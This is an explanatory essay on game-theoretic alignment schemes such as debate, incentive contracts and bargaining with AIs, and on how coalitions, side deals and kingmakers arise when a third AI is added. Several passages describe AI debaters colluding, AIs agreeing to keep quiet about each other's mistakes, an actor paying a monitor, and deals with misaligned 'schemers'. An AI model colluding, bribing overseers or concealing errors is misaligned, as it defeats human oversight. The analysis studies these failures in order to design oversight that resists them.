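# How two-party alignment schemes change when a third AI enters

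## What do two-party alignment schemes assume?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Some alignment research uses game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. Researchers specify the players, what each can do and what each wants, then look for rules under which an AI gets its best outcome by being honest or obedient.

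Many of these analyses have exactly two players. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that most safety research has considered one AI, and often one human. It adds that schemes which set AIs against each other fail if the AIs collude, and that few researchers have checked how robust these schemes are.

A patient choosing between an operation and a drug may rely on an AI because she cannot weigh the medical evidence herself. The AI may know which treatment is better and still not tell her. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models an AI that gains when the human adopts its answer. If the patient initially doubts the better treatment and the AI's evidence is too weak to change her mind, the AI does better by recommending the treatment she already favors. Debate, incentives and bargaining are three ways to change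 this.

### Three schemes for one patient

In debate, two AIs argue before the patient, who acts as judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the basic rules. Both AIs see the question and commit to an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Each AI tries only to win, and one AI's win is the other's loss.

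The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. If so, the hope is that both AIs will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing alone. Later researchers have proved results of this kind for particular protocols. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if the answering AI is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has the stronger property that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. The guarantee, then, is that an AI that cares only about winning does best by telling the truth.

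The patient could instead give one AI incentives to work for her. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) defines it as one in which a principal delegates a task to an agent and offers a contract that ties payment to the outcome. For an AI, the reward it receives in training can take the place of payment. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with interpreting an AI's reward model as an incomplete contract. The patient faces two difficulties that *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) carries over from economics. She does not know what the AI is capable of (adverse selection), and she cannot see whether it made the effort to do the work properly (moral hazard).

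In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a designer who knows neither the AI's preferences nor its abilities, and who sets rewards that depend on what the AI reports about itself. In the model, an AI can understate its abilities but not overstate them. Under a suitable reward schedule, the AI does best by reporting truthfully and then following the recommendation it receives. The schedule also has to deter an AI from misreporting first and disobeying afterwards. This approach has limits even with a single AI. In one of their examples, the more capable models are also the more biased ones, and the designer learns nothing useful by asking, so she can only fix one set of permitted actions for every type of AI.

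The third possibility is to bargain. The patient offers the AI something it values, perhaps resources for a goal of its own, in return for candid advice. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes such deals with misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Humans would compensate them for helping to make later AIs safe. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs so that they find modest offers attractive. A risk-averse AI would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. Such an AI might also prefer a small payment to a rebellion that would probably fail.

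*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies bargaining theory to what each side can give or withhold, whether or not they negotiate explicitly. Humans supply labour and chips and can make the AI worse off, while the AI affects humans through what it produces and the resources it uses up. The paper gives a pessimistic view of how long such a partnership lasts when one side is far more capable.

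The guarantee here seems the weakest of the three. A deal that both sides accept voluntarily should leave each, by its own estimate, at least as well off as with no deal. But accepting a deal doesn't ensure that either side will keep its word, and Redwood Research treats credible commitment as a fundamental challenge. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* offers one response, which is to favour deals that the parties can verifiably complete in the near term, so that little depends on long-term promises.

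### What a player can secure alone

Debate has the firmest mathematical footing because it is a zero-sum game, meaning the players' payoffs always add to zero. A small example shows why that helps. Suppose debater A can argue either from clinical trials or from the patient's own records, and debater B has time to prepare a rebuttal to only one. The patient awards points, and the table gives A's score.

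| | B prepares for trials | B prepares for records |
|---|---|---|
| A argues from trials | −1 | 2 |
| A argues from records | 1 | 0 |

If A always argues from trials, B prepares for trials and A loses a point. If A always argues from records, B prepares for records and the score is 0. So the most A can guarantee with a fixed plan is 0. B can limit its loss to 1 by always preparing for trials, but only to 2 by always preparing for records. Between 0 and 1, the result depends on who outguesses whom.

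Randomising closes the gap. If A argues from trials one time in four and from records otherwise, its average score is ¼ × (−1) + ¾ × 1 = ½ when B prepares for trials, and ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0 = ½ when B prepares for records. A therefore averages ½ whichever B prepares for, even if B knows the odds A is using. B can stop A from averaging more than ½ by tossing a fair coin to choose its preparation, because A then averages ½ with either argument.

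John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a number always exists in a finite two-player zero-sum game, a result whose history Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, recounts. In the notation of Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, the minimax theorem is

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V,

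where A is the table of payoffs, x and y are the probabilities with which the two players choose their rows and columns, and V is the value of the game. In the example V is ½.

A player can secure a payoff of at least V whatever the opponent does. The player need not trust the opponent, predict it or know what it wants, and may get more than V if the opponent blunders. But the theorem guarantees only points. Debate informs the patient only if the strategy that secures the most points is also the honest one, and debate relies on the claim that lies are harder to defend to make this true.

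The other two schemes cannot use the theorem in the same way, since the patient and her AI can both gain from good advice. Their analysis relies on equilibrium and must account for the order of moves. Suppose the AI threatens to withhold all advice unless the patient hands over nine tenths of what the advice is worth. If she believes the threat and gives in, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if she refused, the AI would do better to accept a smaller share than to stay silent and get nothing. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every later point of the game, including points the players never expect to reach.

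### From one coalition to three pairs

A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their choices for joint gain. With two players, the only possible coalition includes both. It poses little threat to any of the three schemes. The two debaters have no joint gain to share because their scores sum to zero. The contract and bargaining schemes are meant to help the patient and her AI coordinate.

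The protection in debate depends on keeping the debaters' scores opposed. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but pointed out that the two could then collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. They thought repeating the debate would not cause this problem, since the optimal strategy in a series of zero-sum games is still to treat each game separately. The protection also depends on the patient being a judge rather than a third player, because the analysis treats her verdict as part of the rules, so neither debater can make a deal with her for it.

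Three players can form three different pairs, each of which leaves one player out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that the essential feature of a three-player zero-sum game is that any two players can gain by combining against the third.

Hughes and colleagues use a game called Matching that shows how large the effect can be. Put in medical terms, a hospital divides 12 credits among three AI advisers for each case. If all three recommend the same treatment, each gets 4. If one dissents, it gets nothing and the other two get 6 each. (The credits add to 12 and not to zero, but game theorists call this a constant-sum game and analyse it identically: subtract 4 from each payoff.)

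Suppose each adviser tosses its own fair coin to choose between the operation and the drug. An adviser then agrees with both colleagues a quarter of the time, with exactly one of them half the time, and with neither a quarter of the time. Whichever treatment it picks, it earns an average of ¼ × 4 + ½ × 6 + ¼ × 0 = 4 credits. No adviser can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

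Now suppose advisers A and B secretly use the same coin flip. C earns 4 when it agrees with them, which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise. C's average falls to 2, while A's and B's rise to 5 each. If A and B can also learn C's recommendation in advance, they both choose the opposite and earn 6 each, leaving C with nothing.

The equilibrium was stable against any adviser acting alone, but two advisers acting together could break it. This is a general weakness of Nash equilibrium as a safety guarantee, because it only rules out gains from changes that one player makes alone. The minimax theorem still applies if we treat A and B as a single opponent. C can secure an average of 2 credits, whatever the other two do, by keeping its own coin secret, but that is only half of an equal share.

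A and B's arrangement is a side deal, which is an agreement between some of the parties, outside the official rules, that changes what they do or report. It may involve a side payment, which is anything of value that passes between them to make the deal worthwhile. Von Neumann and Morgenstern explain that a side payment might be necessary because either partner could leave to join the third player. A partner who gains a great deal may therefore give the other part of it to keep the pair together, so the pairs that never form still affect how the actual pair divides its gain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not expect theory to predict which pair would form. There may also be no division that satisfies every pair, in which case game theorists say that the core is empty.

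A third party can affect the outcome without gaining anything. A kingmaker is a player that cannot win but whose choice decides which other player does. If the patient has already ruled out one AI's recommendation, that AI may still determine which of the other two recommendations the patient follows by endorsing one of them.

### The roles a third AI can take

"Adding a third AI" can mean several different things, and the results differ with the role.

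The third AI may be another debater that gives its own answer and also tries to win. Sornwanee analysed debaters who commit to answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and who play a subgame perfect equilibrium. Under one set of conditions, which includes only two possible answers and debaters with a slight preference for the human to be wrong, all debaters answer truthfully if their number is even and falsely if it is odd. Adding a third debater to a pair would therefore make all the answers false, even without a side deal between debaters. Under a different set of conditions the pattern is reversed, so the result doesn't show that even numbers are better in general.

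The third AI may be a supervisor that observes the AI advising the patient and either reports to her or restricts the adviser. Bergemann and colleagues study a weak monitor over a strong actor. They construct a menu of reward schedules for the monitor to pick from. Even if the monitor has an unknown bias, its best pick is a schedule that makes the actor choose what the human wants. This result describes what is best for each AI individually. If the actor can pay the monitor to pick differently, that is another problem, which the economist Jean Tirole modelled for human organisations.

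The third party may be a second agent that also works for the patient, who can then tie each AI's reward to the other's behaviour. Bergemann and colleagues show that such coupled rewards can come close to the human's ideal outcome when the designer knows enough about the form the biases may take. They also show that scoring each AI on its reports about the other can in principle bring about any outcome, provided that the AIs hold distinct beliefs about each other and that rewards are free and unlimited. They present this second result as a benchmark. Both methods make each AI's reward depend on the other AI, which gives the two something to coordinate about.

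The third AI may be another bargainer. Suppose the AI that prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 values money at its square root. The sure payment is then worth about 6.3 to it and the gamble 5. If the third AI helps it, raising the chance of success to 95 percent in return for half the winnings, the gamble is worth 0.95 × √50, or about 6.7. The first AI would have kept its bargain on its own, but now it has a reason to break it. The patient can also use a third bargainer, since she belongs to two of the three possible pairs and can use one AI's offer to seek a better one from the other.

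Finally, the third AI may be a rival adviser with a different bias. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but also favours one manufacturer's drugs. Because every drug has a single manufacturer, the biases cancel when all the relevant companies take part, and the average of the AIs' objectives is the doctor's own. In this setting, the additional AI is supposed to help the doctor, because the AIs compete to influence her decision.

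## Why can three parties fail to find a stable agreement?

A hospital consults three AI advisers, A, B and C, and pays a fee of 1 whenever at least two of them agree on a treatment. The advisers who agree can divide the fee however they like. Suppose A and B agree and take half each. C gets nothing, so it would gain by offering B 0.6 and keeping 0.4. B would also gain from that deal, but A would get nothing.

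Cooperative game theory covers situations like this, in which groups of players can make binding agreements. It models what each possible group could get for itself and leaves out who makes which offer and when.

### What each group can get for itself

A characteristic function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, including single players and all players together. The lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory* call this number the coalition's worth, meaning the amount of money or utility its members can divide among themselves. Using one number per coalition assumes that members can transfer value to each other freely, as they could with money. In the hospital's game, a single adviser is worth 0, any pair is worth 1, and all three together are also worth 1. Game theorists call this the three-player majority game.

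A division of the total is in the core if no coalition could leave and give every one of its members more. If N is the group of all players and xᵢ is player i's share, the shares must satisfy

sum of xᵢ over N = v(N), and sum of xᵢ over S ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

With two players, these conditions are easy to meet. Suppose a patient can get 2 alone, an AI can get 1 alone, and together they can get 10. Any division of the 10 that gives the patient between 2 and 9 is in the core. More generally, a two-player game has a stable division whenever the players can get at least as much together as they can separately, because one can take what it could get alone and the other can take the rest. The division may not be fair. The AI could take 8 and leave the patient with 2, and she would have no better alternative.

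### A fee that any two can take

For the three advisers, each pair must receive at least the 1 that it could take by leaving:

x_A + x_B ≥ 1, x_A + x_C ≥ 1, x_B + x_C ≥ 1.

Each share appears twice, so adding the three lines gives 2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 3. But the shares add up to 1, which would mean 2 ≥ 3. No division satisfies all three pairs, so the core is empty.

The offers can go round in a circle, as in this sequence:

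| Deal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B split the fee equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C offers B 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A offers C 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B offers A 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each new deal benefits both advisers who make it, but after three deals the advisers are back where they started. Splitting the fee equally among all three doesn't help, because any two could make their own deal and get half each instead of a third.

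An empty core means that no division will last while everyone is still free to consider other offers. But if A and B sign a contract that neither can leave, their first deal stands and the bargaining ends. The bargaining procedure then matters a great deal, since being early or running out of time can decide who gets left out.

### How much the third party has to add

The majority game is an extreme case because the third adviser adds nothing once two have agreed. Suppose instead that a pair can secure only a, while all three together can still get 1. Adding the three constraints gives 2 ≥ 3a, so the core is empty if a is more than 2/3. If a is 2/3 or less, the core contains the equal division, which gives each pair 2/3, so no pair can gain by leaving.

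If any player takes more than 1 − a, the other two would leave. At a = 0.6, each player can take at most 0.4, which leaves some room for bargaining. At a = 0.8, each can take at most 0.2, so the three shares add up to no more than 0.6 and cannot use up the total of 1.

How much a pair can secure may depend on how the third player can respond. In the Matching game, two advisers who outvote the third take all 12 credits. If a breakaway pair must announce its recommendation before the third adviser chooses, the third simply agrees and everyone gets 4. A pair is then worth 8 of the 12 credits, and the equal split is the only division in the core. If the pair can instead flip a shared coin in secret or see the third adviser's choice in advance, it is worth more than 8, and the core is empty.

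*Cooperative Game Theory* distinguishes the alpha-core, which assumes that outsiders respond to a coalition, from the beta-core, which assumes that the coalition responds to outsiders. The alpha-core is at least as large as the beta-core, because a coalition that moves first has to allow for the worst reply. For a group of AIs, this suggests that controlling who commits first, and who can see that commitment, may remove the gain from a side deal without changing the rewards.

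Constant-sum games are a particularly bad case. Forgó gives them as an example of a large class in which the core can be empty. With three players, any pair can take everything except what the third can secure alone, so in the core nobody could receive more than that. If teaming up brings any gain, the amounts the three players can secure alone add up to less than the total, so some of the total is left over and no division is in the core. The fixed total that protects a debate between two AIs therefore doesn't protect a debate between three who can compensate each other, because every pair then has something to take from the third.

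### The general test for a core

The core can also be empty when the pairs are worth different amounts. Suppose a patient, an AI adviser and an AI supervisor can get 1 together and nothing alone. The patient and the adviser could get 0.9 without the supervisor, the patient and the supervisor could get 0.7, and the two AIs could get 0.6. As before, each player belongs to two pairs, so a stable agreement is possible only if the three pairs' worths add up to at most twice the total. Here they add up to 2.2, so the core is empty.

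If the patient reduces the value of the AIs' side deal to 0.4, the sum falls to exactly 2 and one division becomes stable, in which the patient gets 0.6, the adviser 0.3 and the supervisor 0.1. If she reduces the side deal's value further, to 0.2, her share in a stable agreement can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. She can therefore restore a stable agreement by making the side deal less valuable, without having to prevent it.

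The Bondareva–Shapley condition extends this test to any number of players. Olga Bondareva published it in 1963, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, arrived at it independently. Give each coalition S a weight λ(S) between 0 and 1, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every such choice of weights,

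sum of λ(S)v(S) over all coalitions ≤ v(N).

*Cooperative Game Theory* explains the weights as shares of time. Each player has one day to divide between coalitions, and a coalition that meets for half the day earns half its worth. The core is non-empty exactly when no timetable earns more than all the players would earn by working together all day. In the majority game, each adviser can spend half a day with each of the other two. The three pairs then earn ½ each, or 1.5 in total, but the three advisers together can earn only 1.

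In a core division every coalition receives at least its worth, so no timetable can earn more than the players already have between them. The harder direction of the theorem is that a core division exists whenever no timetable earns more than this. Bondareva used linear programming to prove results of this kind.

### Fair shares and stable shares

Even when the core is empty, there may be a reasonable way to say how much each player contributes. The Shapley value imagines the players joining one at a time in a random order. Each player receives the amount it adds to those already present, averaged over every possible order:

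φᵢ = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(those before i, together with i) − v(those before i)],

where n is the number of players. In the majority game the first adviser to join adds nothing, the second adds 1, and the third adds nothing. Each adviser comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

The value always exists and is unique. It is the only division rule with three properties: players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who adds nothing beyond what it could get alone gets just that amount, and the shares in two games added together are the sums of the shares in each. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) points out that a party with 2 of 100 parliamentary seats can have the same value as each of two parties with 49, because only contributions count. But any two advisers would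 still abandon the equal division of the hospital's fee.

The Shapley value can lie outside the core even when the core is non-empty. Suppose a patient must authorise any treatment, which makes her a veto player, and needs one of two equally good AIs to carry it out. Any coalition of the patient and at least one AI is worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. If either AI received a share, the patient and the other AI could leave it out and split that share between them, so the only division in the core gives the patient everything. Her Shapley value is only 2/3, because she comes first in a third of the orders in which the three can join, and then she adds nothing. Each AI's Shapley value is 1/6.

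Here a third party makes the outcome more predictable and strengthens the patient's position, but only if the AIs remain rivals. The core depends only on what each group could obtain by itself. The two AIs could obtain nothing without the patient, so the core doesn't reflect what they could demand by refusing to deal with her separately. If they made a binding agreement to bargain as one, the patient would again face a single partner, and any division between her and the pair would be in the core, including one that left her with very little.

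### When larger groups are worth more to join

A game is convex if a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. In symbols,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

for all coalitions S and T. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971, in *Cores of Convex Games*, that every convex game has a non-empty core. The Shapley value is always in it, at the centre of gravity of the core's corners.

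To see why, suppose the players join in a fixed order and each receives the value it adds on joining. In a convex game, a player never adds less by joining a larger group. If some players left to form their own coalition, joining in the same order, each would join a group no larger than before and so add no more than it already received. Their coalition therefore couldn't give all its members more.

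Suppose a single player is worth 0, a pair is worth a and all three together are worth 1. A player who joins one other adds a, and a player who joins two adds 1 − a. The game is convex if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means a is at most 1/2. When a is between 1/2 and 2/3, the game isn't convex, but its core is still non-empty.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Network Threat Detection by Knowledge Graph, Large Language Model*, apply Shapley's theorem to three language-model agents that look for threats on a computer network. One agent maintains a graph of user activity, another estimates risks, and a supervisor answers questions from human analysts. They assume that the game is convex and conclude that the agents can share credit stably. They consider convexity plausible because the three agents together detect more than any smaller group, but that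 doesn't establish convexity. If each pair achieved 80 percent of what the three achieve together, the three would still do better than any pair, but the core would be empty. One would have to measure what each agent adds to each smaller group before relying on the theorem.

### Settling the matter by convention

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed another solution, the stable set, which can exist when the core is empty. One division dominates another if some coalition could bring it about and every member would get more. A stable set is a collection of divisions in which none dominates another, and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it. Both conditions apply only to divisions that use up the total and give each player at least what it could get alone.

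In the majority game, one stable set consists of the three divisions in which two advisers get half each:

(½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½).

Switching from one equal two-way split to another benefits only one adviser, who cannot force the change alone. In any other division, at least two advisers get less than half, so both could gain by forming an equal partnership.

According to Forgó, von Neumann and Morgenstern regarded a stable set as a standard of behaviour within a society. Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, interprets it as a shared belief about which outcomes are plausible, so that coalitions don't bother to move to implausible ones. Suppose the advisers all expect equal partnerships. If C offers B 0.6, B can foresee that A and C would both prefer to split the fee equally, which would leave B with nothing. B may therefore turn down the offer and keep its half.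 The convention can hold even though each equal split would be vulnerable if advisers took such offers at face value.

However, a game can have many stable sets. In another convention for the same game, C always gets 0.1 while A and B divide the remaining 0.9 however they like. If someone proposes giving C more, A and B can both gain by returning to the convention. If someone proposes giving C less, C and whichever of the others has the smaller share can both gain by returning to it. The same reasoning works for any fixed share for C below ½, including zero, and either A or B could be the outsider instead. The theory doesn't predict which stable set the players will settle on. If one of them were the patient, they could settle on a convention that treats every pair alike or on one that always gives her 0.1.

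Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that every three-player game has a stable set if merging coalitions never loses value and cooperation brings some gain. But *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* (Lucas, 1968) gives a ten-player game with no stable set. Nisan compares part of it to a game of hot potato. One of three players has a poor payoff and can always pass it to another by making a deal with two further players, who gain a little more each time. Labeling some of these divisions of the payoff plausible and the rest implausible always leads to a contradiction.

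### Agreements that nobody can enforce

The deals so far have been binding. If the players can talk but cannot make binding commitments, each must consider whether its partners will keep their promises.

Robert Aumann introduced the strong Nash equilibrium in 1959. It is a set of strategies from which no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its members, assuming everyone else's strategy stays the same. An ordinary Nash equilibrium rules out only beneficial deviations by single players. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) argues that an agreement without binding commitments is meaningful only if it is self-enforcing. Its coalition-proof Nash equilibrium has to withstand only deviations that are themselves self-enforcing. A single player's deviation always counts as self-enforcing, but a group's counts only if no smaller group within it would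 gain from a further self-enforcing deviation.

The difference can determine whether AIs will report each other's mistakes. Suppose a patient asks two AIs, A and B, to check each other's work, and they receive the following payoffs, with A's listed first. The numbers come from a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996).

| | B keeps quiet | B reports |
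|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A reports | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each AI does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report and get 0. This is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because they would each get 1 if they both kept quiet. But it is coalition-proof, because either AI could gain by breaking an agreement to keep quiet. If they could make the agreement binding, they would both keep quiet and the patient would learn nothing. Whether AIs would keep a promise they could profitably break is an empirical question.

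Three players may have no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders describe a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. If everyone tosses a separate coin, all three match a quarter of the time, and players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. If players 1 and 2 both choose heads instead, they break even on average, and neither has a reason to back out. But once player 3 knows this, it can choose tails and win every time. The other Nash equilibria fail in a similar way.

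Moreno and Wooders restore stability by letting players 1 and 2 share a coin flip that player 3 cannot see. Each player's average payoff is then zero, and no player or group can do better. Players 1 and 2 stay together because they always win or lose the same amount, so player 3 has nothing to offer either of them.

The pair in Matching has no such bond. If A and B share a secret coin flip, A could tell C the result so that A and C both recommend the opposite of B. Each would earn 6 credits, one more than A averages with B. Neither A nor C would then gain by switching to B's side, so the betrayal is self-enforcing. C can break up the pair without any contract or payment, by being available as a partner.

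Moreno and Wooders also identify a condition under which such problems do not arise. A player's option is removed if another is strictly better for that player, whatever the others choose from their remaining options. If repeating this step leaves each player with only one option, the result is coalition-proof. A designer who could make honesty strictly best for each AI, whatever the others did, would therefore be protected against non-binding side deals among any number of AIs. The two AIs that check each other's work already face incentives of this kind, but a binding agreement would still be enough to keep them both quiet.

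## When can a party that cannot win decide who does?

So far, players have joined a pair because they gained from it. A player with nothing to gain can also decide the outcome. Suppose three gladiators with strengths 3, 4 and 5 fight until only one remains. On each turn, a gladiator chooses an opponent. The weaker of the two drops out, and the stronger loses as much strength as the weaker one had. The gladiator with strength 3 moves first.

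If gladiator 3 attacks gladiator 4, 3 drops out and 4 is left with a strength of 1, so gladiator 5 wins the final fight. If 3 attacks 5 instead, 5 is left with a strength of 2 and 4 wins. Gladiator 3 loses either way but chooses the winner, which makes it a kingmaker.

Gladiator 3 is the kingmaker because it moves first, not because it is the weakest. The survivor of the first fight has a strength of at most 2, while the gladiator who stayed out still has at least 3. The one who stays out therefore always wins, and the first mover never does because it has to fight. If 5 moved first, it would be the kingmaker and could make 3 the winner by attacking 4.

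In the game of Nim, adding a third player can create a position where someone who cannot win decides who does. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose one heap has one counter and another has two. With two players, the first can win by taking one counter from the larger heap, which leaves one counter for each player. With three players, the same move lets the third player win, and any other move leaves a single heap for the second player to take. Propp points out in *Three-player impartial games* (1998) that nobody has a winning strategy here, because any two players can stop the other one.

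### What an indifferent player will do

Gladiator 3 gets nothing whichever opponent it attacks, so it cannot gain by changing its choice. If it attacks 5 with probability p and 4 otherwise, 4 wins with probability p and 5 wins with probability 1 − p. Every value of p from 0 to 1 gives a subgame perfect equilibrium, including one in which 4 always wins and one in which 5 always wins, so the theory rules out only a win for 3.

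In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so if one player is indifferent between two outcomes, choosing either one can't hurt the other player. With three players, one player's payoff determines only the total the other two receive, so a choice that makes no difference to that player can still change how the other two split the total.

Assuming that players are selfish doesn't fill this gap. *Player preferences in N-player games* (Edixhoven and Kosters, 2018) tries to simplify three-player games by assuming that players take a certain win when they can and prefer a possible win to a certain loss. These assumptions don't rank a kingmaker's two options, and players also can't compare some earlier positions that lead to such choices. The paper then adds an assumption of prudence, which roughly means that players avoid options with more ways to lose.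 This makes many more positions comparable, but a prudent kingmaker still has no reason to favour either rival.

Almost anything could therefore decide who wins. If only gladiator 4 can offer 3 a payment, a penny is enough. If 4 and 5 can both make binding offers, each would rather give up most of the prize than lose it all, so 3 could end up with nearly everything despite being unable to win. Gladiators 4 and 5 could try to avoid a bidding war by agreeing to split the prize whoever wins, but 3 could tempt either of them away with a better offer. This is the majority game again, because any two gladiators can secure the whole prize between them and none can secure it alone.

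A promise to pay after the fight is worth less, because the winner has no reason to keep it unless the two expect to deal with each other again. Even if the prize cannot be split, the excluded player may still affect the outcome. *Stable Winning Coalitions* gives an example in which two players form the only stable coalition and either could win, but the third player decides which of them does.

*Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (Mahesh, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) studies repeated three-player games in which one player can pay to change what the others earn from dealing with it. In one game, based on three sellers placing stands around a circular island, players gain by being far apart. The paying player can secure the highest total in the long run at an arbitrarily small cost per round. The method relies on opponents eventually learning to play any strategy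 that is always best for them, so the payments only need to be large enough to create such a strategy.

A player who cannot win loses nothing by retaliating. Around 1950, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a rule that such players should hurt whoever had hurt them most. Duncan (2016), in *Mitigating Non-Strategic Coalitions*, objects that players may disagree about who is to blame and which move would hurt that player most. Propp adds that a strategy based on this rule works only if opponents can tell when they have lost.

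An AI with no stake in the result is therefore not a safe referee in an oversight scheme, because it has no reason to turn down a small reward for corrupting that result. A debate that rewards only the winner puts a third debater in this position once that debater can no longer win.

### How game-playing programs handle ties

The same problem arises in programs for games with several players. A program for a two-player game such as chess looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games* (Luckhardt and Irani, 1986) generalised this to max-n search, in which each position has a payoff for each player. The program works backwards from the end of the tree and assumes that each player picks the move with the highest payoff for itself.

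In *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Sturtevant and Bowling (2006) use an example in which player 1 chooses one of three moves and player 2 then chooses between two outcomes. Payoffs are listed in order for players 1, 2 and 3.

| Player 1's move | Player 2's options | Player 2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 3, 5) or (6, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 5) |
| b | (6, 4, 0) or (3, 5, 2) | (3, 5, 2) |
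| c | (6, 4, 0) or (1, 4, 5) | either |

After move c, player 2 chooses between (6, 4, 0) and (1, 4, 5), and gets 4 either way. If the program assumes that player 2 will pick the first, it chooses c, for a predicted payoff of 6. If it assumes the second, it chooses b, for a predicted payoff of 3. Player 2's indifference has the same effect on player 1 as a kingmaker would, although player 2 does quite well and so isn't a kingmaker in the strict sense.

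When max-n has a choice between tied moves, each leads to an equilibrium, but the equilibria can have very different payoffs. A program that plays c for a possible 6 may get 1, less than it would have got from b. Luckhardt and Irani, who proved that max-n finds an equilibrium, concluded that the choice doesn't matter because every tied move leads to one. Sturtevant (2003) proved in *Multi-Player Games* that there is no limit to how wrong the computed value can be if the program misjudges how opponents break ties.

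He gives an example from the card game Hearts, where players try to avoid points and the queen of spades is worth 13. Player 1 can lead the ace of spades or a low club. If player 1 leads the ace, player 2 must play either the king or the queen of spades and will score 0 either way. Playing the queen gives player 1 the 13 points, while keeping it leaves them for player 3 later. If player 1 leads the club, player 3 takes the queen whatever player 2 does. Max-n may give the two leads the same value, even though only the club ensures that player 1 avoids the queen.

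One response is to treat all the other players as a single opponent. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) describes this as a "paranoid" search. In the table, the worst result for player 1 under this assumption is 1 after move a, 3 after move b and 1 after move c, so the program plays b. This restores the minimax guarantee, because the program can secure 3 without knowing how player 2 breaks ties. The search is also faster, since it can use shortcuts developed for two-player games. In a three-player card game, Sturtevant and Korf found that it examined about a third as many positions as the best alternative they tested.

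The drawback is that a paranoid program guards against moves that would be foolish for its opponents. In another of Sturtevant's Hearts hands, the program takes a guaranteed 5 points rather than risk 6, even though it would get 6 only if another player took 13 to cause this.

Neither assumption is clearly better in practice. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) tested several programs on eight games, each against two or three opponents that used max-n. On a scale from −100 (losing every match) to 100 (winning every match), paranoid search averaged −33.5 and max-n −32.7, a difference within the margin of error. But paranoid search did much worse than max-n in a four-player version of Othello (−81 against −48) and better in the board game Blokus (−37 against −47). The opponents weren't conspiring, so the paranoid assumption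 was false in every match. The results don't measure how max-n would have done against opponents that conspired.

Sturtevant and Bowling measured how programs fare when they misjudge each other in Spades, a card game in which players bid on how many tricks they will take and eventually lose points for taking too many. One program tried to avoid extra tricks and another took as many as it could. The cautious program won 74.7 percent of games when each modeled the other correctly, but only 44.0 percent when each assumed that the other shared its aims.

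Their alternative, soft-max-n, keeps all the outcomes that an opponent might plausibly choose. In the table, it would record that move c gives player 1 either 6 or 1 and that move b gives 3. The program still needs a rule for choosing between the moves. It will choose c if it goes by the average, which is 3.5 for c, but b if it goes by the worst case. Sturtevant and Bowling used the average in their examples but acknowledged that there is no reason to think the outcomes are equally likely.

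### Small parties with real power

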